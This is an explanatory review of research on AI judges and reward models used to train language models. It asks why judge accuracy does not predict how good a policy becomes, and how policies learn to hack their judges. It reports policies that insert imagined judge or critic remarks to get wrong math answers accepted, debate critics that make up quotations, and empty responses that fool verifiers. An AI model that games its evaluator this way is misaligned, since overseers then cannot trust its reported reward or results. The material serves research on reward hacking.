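LitBench is a collection of paired stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompts, and the story with more votes counts as the better one. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold evaluator, which agrees with the votes 79% of the time. They used it to choose the better story in about 22,000 other pairs, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices.

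The answer-only judges learned by copying the gold evaluator's verdicts. The reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first, and GRPO rewarded them whenever the final verdict matched. This training did not check whether the reasoning was sound, but it raised the 4B reasoning judge's offline agreement with the gold evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%. When Raychev and colleagues instead trained the judge to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, agreement reached only 64.7%.

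Each judge then trained policies with online DPO, choosing between two fresh stories for each prompt. Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts so that the gold evaluator could compare them with those of other policies. Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. A policy rated $d$ points above another has an estimated chance of winning a comparison of

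$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

### Seven of eight comparisons

The table compares policies trained with answer-only and reasoning judges of the same size. The lead is the difference between the two policies' highest ratings during training.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead, Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
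| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each policy's five best ratings gives the same pattern, with a mean lead of 107 points.

The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating from the gold evaluator dropped from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The judge's verdicts therefore gave no sign of the overoptimization.

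Larger policies reached this stage sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at about step 460, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though Raychev and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Both versions had the same size and format, so neither factor explains the difference. Developers commonly keep the version with the highest validation accuracy, which here would have meant choosing the worse reward.

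Larger gains in accuracy did help. After the 4B judges learned from the gold evaluator's verdicts, the policies they trained reached higher peaks. The peak rose from 476 to 961 with answer-only judges and from 542 to 803 with reasoning judges.

### Why equal accuracy can have unequal effects

The mathematics of DPO shows how two judges with the same accuracy could train different policies. For a given pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the story the gold evaluator prefers, minus the same quantity for the other story. A correct verdict makes the policy reduce the loss $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and a wrong one makes it reduce $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The difference between the two gradients is

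$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The effect of a mistake therefore depends on how strongly, and in what direction, that pair of stories pulls on the weights. This is one reason why scattered mistakes can do less harm than mistakes that all favor one kind of story.

Judges also affect which pairs the policy learns from. The training procedure discards a pair when the judge's verdicts in the two orders cancel out, so two judges can leave the policy with different pairs as well as different labels. Raychev and colleagues did not measure either effect, so this is only a possible explanation of their results.

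### How much weight the reversal can bear

Only five of the eight intervals in the table exclude zero, and the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the particular comparisons the gold evaluator made. Each result comes from one training run, and ratings can change a lot over a few steps. In a related comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, about as much as the average lead. A second set of runs could change some of the individual results, but it would be less likely to reverse the overall pattern of seven wins out of eight.

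The choice of gold evaluator is a bigger problem, because it is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by the same method as the answer-only judges. It may share preferences with them that have little to do with good writing and do not show up in their accuracy on Reddit stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest this could happen if, on unfamiliar stories, trained judges fall back on the preferences of the models they were built from. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the model it was built from, using stories from early and late in training, but have not done so.

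They did check some of the results with a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B. It compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks and preferred the one from the answer-only side in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Where the judges had 4 billion parameters, it preferred the answer-only side in 42.5% of pairs, while the gold evaluator's ratings imply about 69%. Where they had 14 billion, the figures were 62.5% and about 82%. The answer-only side's advantage was therefore much smaller under Qwen3-235B than under the gold evaluator, and there may have been none.

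The stories also became repetitive. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. A reader would notice this only after reading several stories. Like the pleas for help that appeared in every summary, a line that all the stories shared could not affect which one won.

These weaknesses mostly affect the claim that answer-only judges train better writers. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a judge's agreement with an evaluator on human-written stories may not predict how highly that evaluator will rate the policy the judge trains.

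### Larger judges and looser regularization

Judge size predicted ratings more reliably than format did. With a 4B policy, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4B answer-only judge to 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge, so a judge larger than the policy still helped. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, with the 8B judge (1,488) doing slightly better than the 14B judge (1,437). Across all 16 combinations, a fitted line shows ratings rising by about 136 points with each doubling of an answer-only judge's size and 116 with each doubling of a reasoning judge's.

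Weaker regularization helped too. In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its reference model. With an answer-only judge, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's best rating from 357 to 1,122, although the increase was not perfectly regular. A developer who kept $\beta$ high to guard against overoptimization would have given up most of this improvement. But the runs lasted only 260 steps, and the smallest $\beta$ tested was also the best, so they do not show how small $\beta$ can get before it does harm.

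### Reconciling the two studies of reasoning judges

The two studies' results differ but may be consistent, because their reasoning judges were trained differently. Liu and colleagues got highly rated policies only from reasoning judges that had imitated the gold evaluator's written reasoning, and reinforcement learning afterward mainly improved the format of those judges' answers. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and their gold evaluator wrote no reasoning to imitate. Their judges therefore resemble those that Liu and colleagues trained without imitation, which policies learned to hack.

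In both studies, the most successful judges were also the ones most like the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues used a gold evaluator that reasons, and judges that had learned its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues used one that answers immediately, and judges that also answered immediately usually did best. If this resemblance explains the judges' success, neither study shows whether reasoning or answering immediately is better for people.

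Neither explanation is established. The studies also differ in their tasks, training algorithms and whether most of the judges scored responses one at a time or in pairs. To tell the explanations apart, a team could train both kinds of judge to copy a reasoning gold evaluator on the same stories, with and without access to its reasoning, and then ask people to rate the policies trained with each judge.

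### Does accuracy usually predict the outcome?

Studies that compare many reward models give a better idea of how typical this reversal is. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each served as the gold evaluator with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much a policy improved, as scored by the gold evaluator, when optimized against the proxy, as a fraction of the improvement from optimizing against the gold evaluator directly.

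More accurate proxies generally trained better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the policy's weights. But proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. As best-of-N selection became stronger, true quality hardly fell with one gold evaluator but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

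A natural remedy is to test accuracy on responses from the model that will be trained. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO but fell to 0.64 for best-of-N. They used responses from the model before training, so the result doesn't show whether repeating the test during training would help. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two helped both methods slightly. Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly gentle test, because they tend to produce scattered errors.

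How a test set is built can matter more than its size. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of testing 14 reward models on mathematics, where an answer is simply right or wrong. They first measured how badly each reward model held up under best-of-N selection from up to 1,024 solutions. Let $f$ be the curve of true reward and $g$ the curve of proxy reward as selection grows stronger, with $x$ the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ the endpoint. Their measure of overoptimization is

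$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

It is zero if the two curves coincide. Measuring it for one reward model took more than 500,000 calls to that model, so they looked for a test that could predict it with less computation.

The mathematics part of RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from GPT-4. Scores on this design explained at most 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. The most predictive design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and gave credit only if every correct one scored above every incorrect one. Scores on it explained 94% of the variation for one policy model and 84% for another.

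The test designs that predicted overoptimization very well were not always the best at predicting training results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ and 74% of the variation in policies' performance after PPO, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues take this as a warning against designing a test to match a single measure of overoptimization, since the results also depend on the training algorithm and its settings.

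### A high benchmark score with the wrong policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report a wider gap between best-of-N and reinforcement learning in *RewardBench 2*. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores about 25%. They tested 113 reward models on it and also used each to select the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks. The benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the selected responses at 0.87.

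They then used PPO to train policies with 17 of the reward models. All the policies started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models used for training | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
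| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Reward models with very low benchmark scores trained poor policies. But above about 50, a higher score brought no clear benefit, and the reward models with the highest scores trained some of the worst policies. Excluding the three weak reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.72. The reward model with the top benchmark score was also the best of the 17 for best-of-16 selection, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

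Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. A reward model worked best when it came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same base model, so even a fairly close relative was a poor match. A general benchmark score does not reflect this mismatch because it does not depend on which policy the developer plans to train. They also reported scores for the best version of each policy from its training run, so these scores would not show a later decline.

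### Accurate judges that teach slowly

An accurate judge can also fail because it gives a policy too little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues show that accuracy ignores how widely a judge spreads its scores. They call this spread *reward variance* and measure it on the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

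For example, a policy might have just two possible responses, each with a probability of one half and its own adjustable weight. Under ordinary policy-gradient training, the gradient for a response's weight equals the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. If one judge scores the responses 8 and 6, the gradient for the better one is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If another judge scores them 7.01 and 6.99, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both judges rank the responses correctly, but the policy initially learns 100 times more slowly from the second.

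Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the initial reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified policy like the one above, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can raise true reward quickly. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a very high score. Because the variance depends on what the policy writes, the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

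They tested this by training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold standard for true quality. Five proxy reward models had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. A sixth ranked every response as the gold standard did, but with much smaller gaps between scores. This perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy even improved true quality faster than the gold standard itself did. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The sixth reward model was an artificial case, so the negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is usually harmful. A measure averaging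 variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The experiment also shows that accuracy on a fixed sample can be misleading. The proxy that had never trained on the policy's responses was right on 76.2% of pairs from elsewhere but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's responses was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. The first would look much better on the usual offline test, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this accuracy pattern were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking.

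### Too little learning and wrong learning

Slow teaching and reward hacking can both produce a disappointing policy, but they look different during training. In slow teaching, the judge barely separates the policy's responses, so proxy reward and true quality both stay nearly flat. In reward hacking, proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls, as happened with the story-writing policy that dropped from 803 to 501. Either problem could explain the small gains from the best-scoring reward models in RewardBench 2, since a final score does not show how the proxy reward changed.

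The remedies also differ. Longer training or a wider spread of scores can help a policy that is learning too slowly, but would make reward hacking worse. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, with four public reward models, the model that spread its scores most widely produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match.

How much the spread matters depends on how the developer uses the judge. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice, even if its scores are close together. Online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two responses, so differences in spread cannot directly explain the results with story-writing judges. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group, which makes up for small gaps but not for ties. If a judge gives every response in a group a 7, all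 the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

AI judges are prone to such ties. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several responses to the same prompt the same rating. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Two responses that would both receive a 7 can then get different rewards if the judge assigned a higher probability to an 8 for one than for the other.

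## Mathematics problems with hidden answer keys

A language model used as the gold evaluator may share the training judge's errors. Many mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because they have a single correct answer. An experimenter can let an AI judge supply the entire reward, hide the correct answers from both the judge and the policy, and check the judge's verdicts against those answers throughout training. This directly shows whether the judge stays accurate as the policy changes.

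An answer key measures whether the final answer is correct, not whether people prefer the solution. A right answer reached by bad reasoning gets full credit, and a clear solution with a slip in its last line gets none. The key also needs a program to read each answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on solutions by a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected about 14% of the right answers, typically because the answer was in an unexpected form. Such mistakes should be rarer when every answer is a whole number, as in GSM8K.

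### Rising reward and a failing judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights never changed. It read each problem and the policy's solution, then decided whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of eight such verdicts that called the answer right.

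The setup imitates a future in which developers use an existing model to train a more capable successor. The judge got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

To track the judge's accuracy, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

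$\mathrm{TPR}$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers it accepts, and $a$ is the policy's accuracy. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

This is more useful than the share of correct verdicts. Suppose, for example, that a policy gets 700 of 1,000 problems right both early and late in training, but its wrong answers become more convincing.

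| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 700 | 630 | 693 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 300 | 60 | 255 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 87% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.29 |

A judge that accepted every answer would be correct 70% of the time, because 70% of the answers are right. Its MCC would be 0 by convention.

In the real experiment, the reward rose during training while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A developer without the answer key would have seen only the rising reward.

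The policy had learned to write remarks that seemed to come from the judge, or from a critic who could find no mistakes. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

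In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile one at a time, in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy counted the ways in which letters 1 to 7 could remain on the pile and answered 128. That count assumes letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or may type it at any point afterwards, and the correct count is 704. The policy's solution included an imagined critic who "can't find flaws" and an imagined judge who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

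Reward hacking also spread easily to new problems. A policy trained on the true answers earned much higher reward on training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was far smaller for a policy trained on the judge's verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a weakness in the judge may be much the same for every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a policy could learn an exploit on a few problems and use it on the rest.

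Two simple remedies made the problem worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up the hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Training with a critic

Brown-Cohen and Kenton had more success with *debate training*, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge decides. One model plays both parts, with different instructions. If a share $r$ of the judge's verdicts favors the solution, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. This rewards the critic for exposing errors the judge would otherwise miss, so the solver can no longer rely on errors that the critic will expose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their summary that only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic's purpose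 is to make the reward more accurate.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the reward rose less. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then roughly held. Without a critic, it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

Debate's higher peak is a small improvement. The calculated probability that debate had the higher peak is 99.9%, but the team acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The calculation also rests on four runs with a critic, three without a critic and only one with the true answers.

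Staying at the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But some of this stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

Debate helped most when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the team stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, policies hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic alone. In early experiments with the normal judge, the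 team found no benefit from the reply.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. The solver was then losing whether or not its answers were right, so training did little to reward correct ones, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that its accuracy collapsed.

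The team therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized any that went over. This restored the balance, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic also kept the bad habits of complaining about ambiguous wording, using bold type and capitals, and, against the weakened judge, making up quotations from the solution. The team thinks debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the designers restrict the players.

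Instructions did little to prevent this. One told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Both critics ended up behaving the same way because both received more reward when the solver lost. The reward also overrode a harmful instruction when the team told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, and training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

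A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. The team trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the true answers as the reward, and it learned to do this fairly well. They rewarded another critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change after the judge's first assessment.

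### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

The DeepMind experiment used one judge and a weakened version of it, so it shows little about how the choice of judge affects hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang used much smaller models to test more combinations. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Wang ran GRPO on GSM8K with twelve pairs of policy and judge and no KL penalty.

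Each judge received a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and immediately output "yes" or "no" for whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no". The table shows the results on 200 held-out problems for the three Qwen2.5 judges and for a control that based the reward on the true answers.

| Source of reward | Policy | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
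|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B judge | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 3B judge | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B judge | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 7B judge | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| True answers | 0.5B | not applicable | 33% → 32% |
| True answers | 1.5B | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

The weakest of these judges ended up accepting every answer from the smaller policy, though only 9% were right. With the 7B judge, accuracy stayed flat while acceptance rose by 11 or 12 percentage points. In all 12 pairs, average accuracy never rose by more than four points, which is close to the margin of error.

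In the control, which used a larger set of 500 problems, training with the true answers improved the 1.5B policy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The judges' failure to improve that policy was therefore due to the judges, not the training method. For the 0.5B policy, the true answers gave no clear improvement either (2.2 points, interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is not evidence against the judge. The fall to 9% does count as such evidence, because accuracy held steady when the true answers supplied the reward.

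A developer who checked only the responses sampled during training could have missed the problem. With the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's training samples rose from 51% to 74%. Sampling is partly random, so a policy often fails problems that it would solve with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. Training made the policy's choices less random, which brought its samples closer to its greedy answers. At step 50, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

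Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 of them. The first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54. In nearly every pair, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies had not simply learned to write more.

### Better judges held up better

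To compare judges, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* uses the share of wrong answers that a judge newly accepts:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

$\mathrm{FPR}$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. For each pair, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. With the 0.5B policy, the 7B judge's $\mathrm{FPR}$ rose from 16% to 47%, so $h$ is about 0.37. The 1.5B judge's $\mathrm{FPR}$ rose from 45% to 99%, so $h$ is about 0.98.

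A test before training gave some indication of how deeply each judge would be fooled. Wang measured each judge's initial discrimination, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. This is a kind of agreement rate, with the answer key in place of human labels. It ranged from 68% to 89%. Its rank correlation with $h$ late in training was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that were better at the start tended to be fooled less deeply.

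This is evidence that offline quality helps. The test conditions were favorable, because Wang measured discrimination on answers from the same policy that each judge would later train. The 12 pairs share judges and policies, so the interval is too narrow.

The relationship did not hold closely for every judge. An 8B Llama judge and a 7B OLMo judge had almost the same initial discrimination, 84% and 83%, but $h$ reached 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge. No judge in the study was safe. Even the most robust, the 7B Qwen judge, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

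### More accurate verifiers that failed

In other experiments, better offline accuracy made a judge less safe. Huang, Zeng and colleagues studied *verifiers*, judges that can see the reference answer and only have to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. A program checked each answer first, and a verifier then reviewed the answers the program rejected, so that correct answers written in an unusual form could be accepted.

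With an ordinary 1.5B reasoning model as the verifier, the policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the program alone. Huang, Zeng and colleagues then trained the verifier further on examples of correct and incorrect matches. In offline tests, it recognized 62% of the right answers that the program had missed, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But policies learned to exploit it, and the best score with the verifier after the extra training was 55.6.

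Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many AI judges, including leading commercial ones, sometimes accept responses with no substance, even when they can see the reference answer. These responses were nothing like the plausible solutions that fooled Wang's judges. Ordinary test sets contain few such empty responses, so a verifier can do very well on them and still have this weakness.

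Training can reinforce only what the policy produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore proposed measuring the risk of each kind of empty response by multiplying how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. By this measure, a kind of response that makes up 1% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is riskier than one that makes up 0.1% and that the judge always accepts.

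They measured both quantities before training policies against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one kind of empty response. The kind with the highest product came first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which flaws a policy would exploit. Of the two verifiers from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the more accurate one (98% against 93%) failed in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the other failed in only one.

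All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted exploit earns the largest advantage when the judge rejects most of the other responses in its group. On easy problems, many of those responses are correct and also earn the reward, so the exploit gets little advantage.

Lyu and colleagues had to include the empty responses in the policy's earlier training, because otherwise they were so rare that no run exploited them within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first, but not how often the problem would arise in ordinary training.

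These findings are compatible with Wang's correlation. Wang's test used the policy's own plausible mistakes, the kind of error that training later exploited, but the verifiers failed on responses that their offline tests hardly covered. Offline accuracy measures how well a judge handles the kinds of error in the sample, and a judge can improve on those while getting worse on others.

### Self-play and the limit on the gap

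A developer can also use one model as both policy and judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) calls this *self-play*. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question and judged them without seeing the reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou told the model to answer in a fixed format without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training.

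On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen. Optimizing for the judge's verdicts had therefore caused the acceptance rate to rise without a gain in accuracy.

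The possible gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple limit. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\mathrm{FNR}$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate is

$$p = a(1 - \mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR} \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

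The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which at an accuracy of 0.21 would make it 0.79. Before self-play, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones, giving a gap of about 0.51. Self-play raised the gap to about 0.74, close to the maximum.

When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy was about 84%, so the gap could not exceed 0.16. It reached 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The gap can therefore be small because the policy makes few mistakes, even when the judge misses many of them.

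The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy can exceed one minus the starting accuracy if accuracy falls during training. Zhou treats that figure as the practical ceiling because self-play left accuracy almost unchanged. In Wang's experiment, the 0.5B policy started at 33% accuracy, which would put the ceiling at 0.67. With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, it ended with 100% acceptance and 9% accuracy, a gap of 0.91.

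### Errors that fool several judges

If each judge had its own weaknesses, a developer could use one to check another. Zhou tested this by showing the policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of these answers that those judges accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which supplied the reward | 65% | 91% |
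| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

All the judges became easier to fool, including the larger Qwen model. The last row shows a strict ensemble, which accepts an answer only if models from three different families all accept it. It still passed 55% of the errors in this run and 65% on average over all three runs. If the three judges had made mistakes independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the errors in this run (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Requiring unanimity helped little because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers.

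Using a strict ensemble as the reward did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers the ensemble accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a judge outside the ensemble, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. To satisfy three judges at once, the policy had learned to make errors that were more broadly convincing. Policies trained with small judges also learned to produce wrong answers that a stronger judge accepted.

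Zhou's explanation is that a judge looking at a finished answer mostly assesses whether it is plausible, and different models find similar answers plausible. But errors do not always transfer. Wang showed a 3B Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges did so somewhat more often. Perhaps errors must be more convincing to fool a better judge, which also makes them more likely to fool other judges.

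A judge can avoid accepting many wrong answers if it has to write down its own answer for comparison. In a test on 128 questions, Qwen3-4B was able to solve most of the problems, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to solve each problem before scoring. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could still see the policy's answer.

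Zhou also used this kind of judge to supply the reward, this time without showing it the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the change prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy did not rise.

The method needs a judge that can usually solve the problem. A judge working independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. On programming problems, solving the problem first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to essays or advice.

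### What sets the speed and depth of hacking

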